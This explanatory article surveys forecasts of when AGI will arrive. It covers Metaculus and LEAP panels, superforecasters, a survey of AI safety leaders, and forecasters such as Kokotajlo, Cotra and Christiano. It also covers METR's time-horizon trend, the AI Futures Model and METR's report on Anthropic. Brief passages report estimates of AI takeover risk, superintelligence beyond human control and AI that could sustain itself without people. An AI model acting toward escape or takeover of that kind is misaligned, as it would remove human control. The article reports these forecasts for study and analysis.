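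How far a panellist's predicted vote share differs from their own probability of rapid progress depends on how reliable they think the panel is. If they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% to choose it when it isn't, a predicted vote share of 23% means that 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23, where p is their probability of rapid progress. That makes p about 4%. If the expected shares are 60% and 5% instead, p is about 33%. A panellist who missed the distinction and gave their own probability would have meant 23%. titotal suspects that many did, because the question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted misreading it.

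The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question's design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count votes and reward those who predicted them well. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that even a panellist who will call any outcome rapid can provide useful information by predicting what everyone else will say. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

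titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand but thought the answers to this question would always be hard to interpret, and suggested asking for a direct probability as well. That seems right, and it would cost the institute very little. Karger's broader point holds up too. The institute had used the 23% to argue that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Wave 8 asked for a probability and a date, and its median answers support the same conclusion without the disputed figure.

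Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious, which the correction doesn't address. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panellists who thought AI would fall short of the slow scenario had no lower option to choose.

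### Metaculus

Metaculus users have been forecasting the arrival of AGI since August 2020.

| When | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away |
| February 2023 | 2041 |
| February 2024 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a review by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios. Those for 2020 and February 2026 come from 80,000 Hours. In February 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, and 80,000 Hours notes that their dates for a 25% and a 50% chance were both two years later than they had been a year before. Most of the fall from 50 years therefore happened before 2024, and since then the median has moved back and forth within a few years.

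Small changes in the median mean little. The median on Barnett's question was January 2032 when 1,437 people had answered and April 2030 when 1,499 had. The range is more informative. The most recent Metaculus forecast, from about 1,900 people, gives a 25% chance of AGI by late March 2028 and a 25% chance that it will come after October 2036.

Metaculus users' forecasts have also been too early. A companion question covers a "weakly general" AI system, which has to pass easier tests. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for this question, about 25 years earlier than the median forecast made in early 2020. That date has passed, and the median is now September 2027. Both questions require someone to test the system and announce the result, so a capable system could exist for some time before it counted.

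### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, before it set up LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. One question was how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would believe by a given year that AGI exists. Convergence Analysis reports the median answers.

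| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 10% | 48% | 90% |

Only five AI experts answered, so their answers are weak evidence of what the field expects. Around 30 superforecasters answered, and a straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100 puts their median in the late 2070s.

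Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an exceptional record, expected AGI much sooner. In January 2023 it gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, using Metaculus's definition. Its estimate for 2100 was 81%, close to the tournament's 75%. In 2026, the LEAP superforecasters gave a similar 80%. The questions differ, but all three groups thought AGI was likely this century and disagreed about when. By 2026, superforecasters had roughly doubled their mid-century estimate, from 21% by 2050 to 40% by 2047.

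### Why do skilled forecasters disagree?

Part of the difference comes from when the forecasts were made. The tournament's participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and Samotsvety made its forecast less than two months after the release. Metaculus's median moved ten years earlier between February 2023 and February 2024. But timing can't explain the gap between Metaculus and LEAP. Metaculus users had a median of 2033 in early 2026, and the answers LEAP's experts gave a few months later implied a median in the late 2050s.

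Definitions probably matter more in that comparison. A machine could pass Metaculus's four tests in 2031 and still be worse than good lawyers or accountants at much of their work, so it would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition. Someone could therefore agree with both forecasts. Metaculus's definition is stricter in one respect, because its model-car test involves physical work, which LEAP's definition leaves out. The institute could measure the effect of the definition fairly easily by putting Metaculus's question to its own panel.

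Differences in definition do not explain the gap between the tournament's forecasts and Samotsvety's. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also made a forecast using Metaculus's definition and gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Samotsvety gave a slightly higher chance of AGI by 2030. ChatGPT's release may account for some of the gap, but Samotsvety's members had also studied AI closely, whereas the tournament's superforecasters had qualified through their record of forecasting political events.

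People who follow AI closely may forecast earlier dates because they notice progress that others miss. But people who already believe that AGI is near are also more likely to take up the subject, and to answer questions about it on a website where anyone can choose what to forecast. LEAP reduces this selection bias by paying its members to answer every question. It also offers some evidence that expertise alone does not produce early dates. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, few of them statistically significant, between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

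Superforecasters' skill may not carry over to this question either. They earned their reputation on events that mostly resolved within about a year, and Convergence Analysis cites the institute's own warning that they have no track record over long periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent AI progress the most. That is a reason to give Samotsvety's early dates more weight than the group's small size would suggest, though a group can be right about the speed of recent progress and still be wrong about how much progress is still needed.

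## What do AI safety specialists and AI company leaders expect?

AI safety specialists and leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI systems mostly expect AGI sooner than AI researchers in general do. In a February 2026 survey, the median estimate among AI safety leaders was 2033. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away. Both groups follow the technology unusually closely, but many of them probably chose their jobs because they already thought powerful AI was near, and company leaders also have a reason to please investors.

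### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees in what year AGI would become 50% likely and, optionally, 25% likely. To count as AGI, machines had to be able to do more than 90% of jobs, including manual ones. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

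| | 25% chance of AGI | 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 48 | 59 |
| Median | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028–2031 | 2031–2036 |
| Full range | 2026–2040 | 2027–2045 |

Of the 59, 22% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% gave it at least that chance by 2035. Even the latest answer, 2045, is earlier than the 2047 estimate for HLMI in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. Toby Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI would have been in the latest quarter of answers.

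Including physical work in the question made the dates later. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, because robots would probably arrive last. Another pointed out that more than a tenth of jobs, including construction, hairdressing and waiting tables, need something like a human body. If these comments are typical, the group's median for desk work alone would be between 2030 and 2032. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, and its experts' answers still imply a date in the late 2050s, so the two groups disagree more than it first appears.

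The middle half of the 50% dates covers only five years, which measures how much respondents disagreed rather than how uncertain each of them was. The 25% dates allow a rough estimate of a typical respondent's uncertainty. In February 2026, the median 25% date was about four years away and the median 50% date was about seven years away. If AGI is as likely to take more than 7/4 of the median time as less than 4/7 of it, the 75% date is about twelve years away, in 2038. If the distribution is also lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 80% interval runs from about 2028 to 2046.

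Some specialists are very uncertain about when superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, will arrive. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval for its arrival ran from 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

### Whose views did the survey capture?

One critic of the published results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the outlook of a single cluster, centred on effective altruism and a few shared offices. The critic guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of the thinking on AI safety. The organisers had also given attendees memos by some of the cluster's most prominent members, so a poll of attendees could partly repeat the views in those memos.

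An organiser replied that it was fair for an event about existential risk to select people who worry about it. Many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda. The organisers highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did badly.

That dispute was mainly about which risks deserve more money, and it is unclear how a broader guest list would have changed the dates. Another commenter listed five groups outside the cluster, and an attendee thought about half of those groups were decently represented. The list included academic machine-learning researchers, who would probably have moved the median later, and people close to Anthropic, who would probably have moved it earlier.

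Another objection is that the sample may skew the dates early. People who expect AGI in 2080 have little reason to spend their careers on its dangers now, so few of them become AI safety leaders. People who worry about the harms of existing AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The organisers acknowledged that the respondents were self-selected and likely to lean towards concern about these risks.

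Nobody knows how much earlier this selection makes the median. Respondents with earlier dates tended to think human extinction or permanent disempowerment more likely, with a correlation of −0.25. This weak correlation is only limited evidence that choosing worried people hardly affects the dates, because the sample contains nobody with a median after 2045 and so provides little information about the people left out.

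### Three forecasters since 2023

The views of individual specialists are a different kind of evidence, because the same people have explained their reasoning over several years. In *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written discussion in November 2023, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (of the research group Epoch) estimated how long it would be until AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

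| Forecaster | Median in 2023 for 99% of remote jobs | View in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Cotra | 2036 | AI that could sustain itself without people is nearly imminent |
| Erdil | 2063 | Median of 2040 for full automation |

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same basic model, which estimates how much computing power training AGI would take and when a developer will have that much. It treats better algorithms as a reduction in the amount needed. Kokotajlo thought developers would more likely than not succeed by spending more on existing chips. Cotra thought they would probably reach the limit of that approach first and have to wait for chip production to grow. She also expected more trouble turning capable models into useful workers, since the AI products of 2023 were only about as good as those she had imagined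 for 2021.

Erdil gave this kind of model a 50% chance of capturing all or most of what mattered, in which case he would more or less agree with Cotra's date. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Half of his probability therefore followed a forecast with a median of 2036, which alone implies about a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by then. The other half lay mostly decades later and pulled his overall median to 2063.

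About a year later, in the comments on *AI Timelines*, Cotra wrote that her timelines had become substantially shorter. They were now close to those of another commenter, whose estimate was the geometric mean of her original 13 years and Kokotajlo's 4, or about 7 years. AI systems had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours, and the improvement seemed to be carrying over into real use. But she had also expected an AI agent that could book her flights and do simple shopping, and none was good enough to use. She didn't know whether this was a sign that impressive test results would fail to speed up real work, and said she was largely deferring to her social circle's view that it was no big deal.

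That admission supports part of the criticism of the summit survey. If specialists in the same circle defer to one another, 59 similar answers are weaker evidence than 59 independent answers would be.

Cotra now works at the evaluator METR. The introduction to Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* says she thinks self-sufficient AI is "nearly imminent". Self-sufficient AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. That is in some ways harder than replacing remote workers, because the AI would have to maintain power stations and chip factories. Her co-author, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, thinks it may never happen.

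At the time of Cotra's comments, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was still 2027. By January 2026 he had moved it to the end of 2030, but the AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier. In a podcast discussion with Erdil (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

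Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has moved the furthest. His median for full automation is 2040, 23 years earlier than the median he gave in 2023 for automating remote jobs, even though full automation sounds more demanding. Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree about how likely AI research is to speed itself up enough within three years to produce something like ten years' progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Both agreed that even Erdil's estimate is high enough that society needs a plan for it.

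### Paul Christiano's forecast

In an interview published on 16 November 2026 (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano saw "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year", assuming that developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

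If Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year stayed the same each year, the median would fall around the middle of 2028, since the total would reach 5/9, or 56%, after two years. Christiano did not make this extrapolation, and the yearly chance could rise as AI improves or fall if current methods stall. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now gives a single year about twice the probability he then gave to the rest of the decade, though the milestones may not match exactly.

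*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board member pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and to a finding by METR about Anthropic. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. His main recommendation, which hardly promoted OpenAI, was that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft.

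Many other specialists shortened their timelines in the same month. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, describes this in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) as a response to METR's report on the pace of AI research inside Anthropic. If so, the new forecasts do not independently confirm one another, because a flaw in the report would affect all of them. Mowshowitz thought many people were only now taking account of evidence they should have accepted months earlier, and that some were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

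### What company leaders have said

In early 2025, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Amodei uses this term for systems more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields. How confident they were is unclear. According to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, phrases such as "we expect" suggest a probability above 50%, but not all of their statements were as strong. In February 2025, for example, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Someone who believed that could easily have a median estimate of 2028. Redwood Research expected the 2027 prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of that year.

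In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, while warning that it might fail. These dates are goals more than forecasts. A company may set a goal that it has only, say, a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious deadline makes people work faster. The dates therefore show what OpenAI considers possible, but they are poor estimates of its median forecast.

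Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His timeline shortened quickly during 2026, as the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year at most, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. The latest date in these estimates therefore moved from 2031, or 2032 with the extra year, to 2029. In June he also said that AGI would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, which would easily make it transformative AI. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* also reports the October estimate. Hassabis did not attach a probability to that estimate, so it is hard to know how surprised he would be if AGI took until 2032.

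Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* on 4 May 2026 that he saw "a likely chance (60%+)" of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). He meant that a leading model could train its own successor without help. He put the chance for 2027 at 30%. If the total is exactly 60%, another 30% remains for 2028. Someone who shared his view and had not seen it happen by the end of 2027 should then give 2028 a chance of 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

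Clark relied mainly on public evidence. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, and a human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times for a May 2025 model to 52 times for an April 2026 model. In another test, AI systems tried to improve small models by further training and scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for human teams. Clark concluded that AI could already do much of the engineering in AI research, and perhaps all of it, but had not yet shown the creativity that the rest may require. If automation has not happened by the end of 2028, he thinks that will reveal a fundamental flaw in current methods that people will have to fix. Like Erdil's 2023 forecast, Clark's predicts a short wait if current methods are enough and a potentially long one if they are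 not.

### Do company insiders know better?

Anthropic's staff expect much faster AI progress than the US public does, according to *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 91% of staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. On average, staff expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do the work that fills 75% of their working hours, while employed adults expected 28%. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August 2026.

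The questions about people's own work exaggerate the disagreement, because many of Anthropic's employees write software, which AI does unusually well, while the US workforce includes nurses and roofers. A roofer and a programmer could agree about the future of AI and still give very different answers. The question about Nobel-level discoveries isn't about the respondent's own job, and the gap there is still 52 percentage points.

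The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so they must disagree mainly about how fast it will improve. Anthropic staff may expect faster progress because they know about unreleased models or promising research, or because people who already expected rapid progress were more likely to apply for jobs there. The survey results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Working at an AI company does not always give someone much knowledge that is relevant to forecasting AI timelines. A commenter on *AI Timelines* argued that most employees do not spend their time finding out how much work current systems can do. An outsider who runs AI agents every day may have more practical experience than most employees, although the minority who work on unreleased agents are ahead of everyone else. If so, a forecast from someone who leads work on unreleased agents would be more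 informative than a poll of the whole staff.

AI company leaders have a commercial incentive to give early dates, because a company that seems close to building AGI can attract investors and talented staff more easily. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), about five weeks after it released the staff survey. Early dates also give governments a reason to regulate, and missing a deadline can be embarrassing. Even so, a chief executive is unlikely to emphasise the possibility that AGI will take until 2050.

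Money doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and still expects AI research to be automated very soon. Erdil joined Google DeepMind, but his median is more than a decade later than the estimate of its chief executive, Hassabis, partly because Erdil's milestone is harder. Christiano and Mowshowitz also think superintelligence could arrive in 2027, and both use this as an argument for slowing AI companies down.

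Outsiders with access to a company's internal systems can check its claims more reliably than people who judge those claims by the company's motives. Mowshowitz thought METR's report from inside Anthropic should not have surprised anyone who had believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace. If he is right, the companies had described their current progress fairly honestly. But their dates for AGI also depend on whether progress continues at that pace and how much is left to do, and outsiders cannot settle either question by inspecting internal systems.

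## How are forecasts made from trends in AI capability?

Some forecasters extrapolate from measurements instead of relying on opinions. They pick a quantity that has been changing steadily, decide what value it would have when AI reaches a milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach that value. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defends this approach partly on the grounds that experts are far from a consensus. Extrapolation still involves a lot of judgement, since forecasters have to choose both the trend and the value that corresponds to the milestone.

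### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra drafted a report that became known as "biological anchors". She guessed that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and asked how many calculations it would take to train a model of similar ability. One anchor was what a person's brain computes in growing up to age 32, which is about a billion seconds and so about 10²⁴ calculations. Another was everything that animals' nervous systems computed over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which depended on how much data a very large neural network would need.

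She then projected how quickly chips would become cheaper, algorithms more efficient and developers' budgets larger, and used these projections to estimate the year in which someone could afford the training. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and by late 2023 she expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote jobs by 2036.

The highest anchor was 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the date depended heavily on how she weighted them. She had little alternative to this method in 2020, because AI systems could do hardly any work that a forecaster could measure. They can now do a great deal of such work, and newer forecasts extrapolate from it.

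### How METR measures time horizons

The evaluator METR gives people with relevant skills a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed less often on the tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results. It can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

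A model with a 27-hour horizon may work for far less than 27 hours. It may also be unreliable on shorter tasks. If b were 1, it would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists the horizons of successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. The horizon rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

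By then METR was running short of difficult tasks. It had enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 in January (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), and in November it added much longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. The new tasks are harder, so the 27-hour figure doesn't belong to the same series as the 12-hour figure from nine months earlier. Comparing the two would misleadingly suggest much slower growth.

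If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every d months, it will reach H hours in d × log₂(H/27) months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the current horizon. Reaching it would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months at the recent pace.

| Length of task | Working hours | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
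| One month | 167 | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year | 2,000 | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| One century | 200,000 | 12.9 | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2034 |

When METR first published the trend in 2025, the time horizon had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* noted that year that it had been doubling every four months since 2024, and projected that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks by the end of 2027 if this continued. Extrapolating from the latest figures gives a slightly earlier date.

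Some statistical evidence supports using the faster rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures, including METR's, showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight trend from 2023 would imply. Reasoning models seemed to be the cause. If so, a forecaster who uses the recent rate is assuming that developers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning models, whereas the seven-month doubling time averages over years of faster and slower progress.

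### What time horizon would amount to full automation?

Nobody knows which row of the table corresponds to AI that could replace a company's programmers, let alone its whole staff. A programmer's job may last for decades, but much of it consists of short tasks, so a system that could do a month's work at a time might be enough. Such a system might also fail at the few tasks that the rest of the work depends on.

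The horizon varies greatly with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* looked at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It tentatively estimated that the horizon of public models on these tasks on 1 March 2026 was between a month and several years at 50% reliability, and much shorter at 90%. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released weeks earlier, was 12 hours.

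AI does worse on tasks where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can mark the answers, but a computer can't mark whether a research direction is promising in the same way. A forecast of full automation has to assume how far skill at checkable work carries over to work that is harder to check.

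Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will stay constant. Someone who can manage a two-year project probably doesn't need many skills beyond those required for a one-year project, so successive doublings may get easier. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working year in spring 2028 instead of autumn. It would also become infinite after 36 months, since 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 36, whereas with a constant doubling time it would always stay finite. The difference between the two curves would be hard to see in a few years of noisy data, but it greatly affects the forecast of anyone who thinks automation requires century-long tasks.

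### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its model to turn trends like these into dates for its milestones: Automated Coder (AI that can replace a company's programmers), Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Its main advantage over a straight extrapolation is that it includes a feedback loop:

1. Training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software gives "effective compute", which determines how capable the AI is.
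2. More capable AI can do a larger share of the coding in AI research, and its research taste improves.
3. The coding done by people and AI, together with the computing power available for experiments, determines how much experimental work the company can do. Research taste determines how much it learns from that work.
4. The resulting discoveries make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and restarts the loop.

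Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, and extra programmers, human or artificial, achieve less if they have to wait for experiments to run. Both effects slow the loop. The model runs the loop many times with different assumptions about these effects, and the spread of results gives a probability for each date. An August revision also accounted for the time needed to train a new model with each improvement, which lowered the estimated probability of very fast acceleration.

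The model originally set the loop's starting point by using METR's time horizon to define how capable an Automated Coder must be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the weaknesses of this method "huge", partly because it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives.

Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecast extrapolates the excess over 1. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model gave a date about five months earlier because its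 doublings speed up as AI takes over more of the work.

The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR trial found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. Todd doubted the staff figure in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because the survey was informal and engineers in METR's earlier research had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Todd cited an estimate of around 1.6 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

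This uncertainty affects the date less than one might expect. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027, a difference of 20 months. The doubling time matters at least as much, and most of the evidence for it comes from the same staff surveys. If staff exaggerate to the same degree in every survey, the estimated doubling time won't be distorted much, but it will be if they become more enthusiastic over time.

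For revenue, the model relates the leading AI company's annualised sales to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Sales have risen tenfold for every 15-point increase in the score. The authors guess how much a company would be earning when it reached Automated Coder, then find when the trend reaches that amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that revenue depends on more than capability, including how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. The authors gave most weight to uplift.

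Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods gave him almost the same date for Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, however, because he supplied the guesses for all three.

 

### How the authors' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo's forecast dates for AGI got later during 2025. In 2026, however, the group's dates moved earlier.

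| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median for Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was based on his judgement of the required horizon rather than on the measured trend, and it alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

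The August dates moved less, and they were very uncertain. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for Automated Coder was January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland expected shortages of training data to slow progress a little and allowed for mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

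Some of the authors had allowed for government intervention in their dates and others had not, so from August all the forecasts described what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible.

Less than three months later they published another update, mainly because of a report from METR.

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic invited them while it was preparing to go public. METR takes no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), but it does accept free use of the companies' models.

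METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

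The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimated 1.9-fold rise in this index's growth rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analysis choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

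Another possibility is that part of the rise was a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than the Opus models before them, and a larger model can score higher without any change in the pace of research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data quite well. Growth at that rate would still be a substantial acceleration.

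Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence for them, but it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot see the reasons for the 80% figure, so for now it rests largely on METR's judgement.

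### From a doubling to a forecast of 2027

Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's estimates to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Speed-ups from different causes multiply, so if progress doubles in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, one way to calculate AI's effect is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. Other causes contribute 2 to the power of 0.2, or 1.15, and multiplying the two effects gives 2. The same calculation gives an AI effect of 1.2 if the overall acceleration is 1.3-fold, and 2.4 if it is threefold.

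An effect of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, by the group's reckoning. It estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
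| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback loop and because the matching runs usually already have AI with better research taste. Adding the requirement that the effect was 1.2-fold in May made the date later, because the runs that met it had slower growth.

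Based on these results, the group forecasts SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, if there is no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had expected SAR soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

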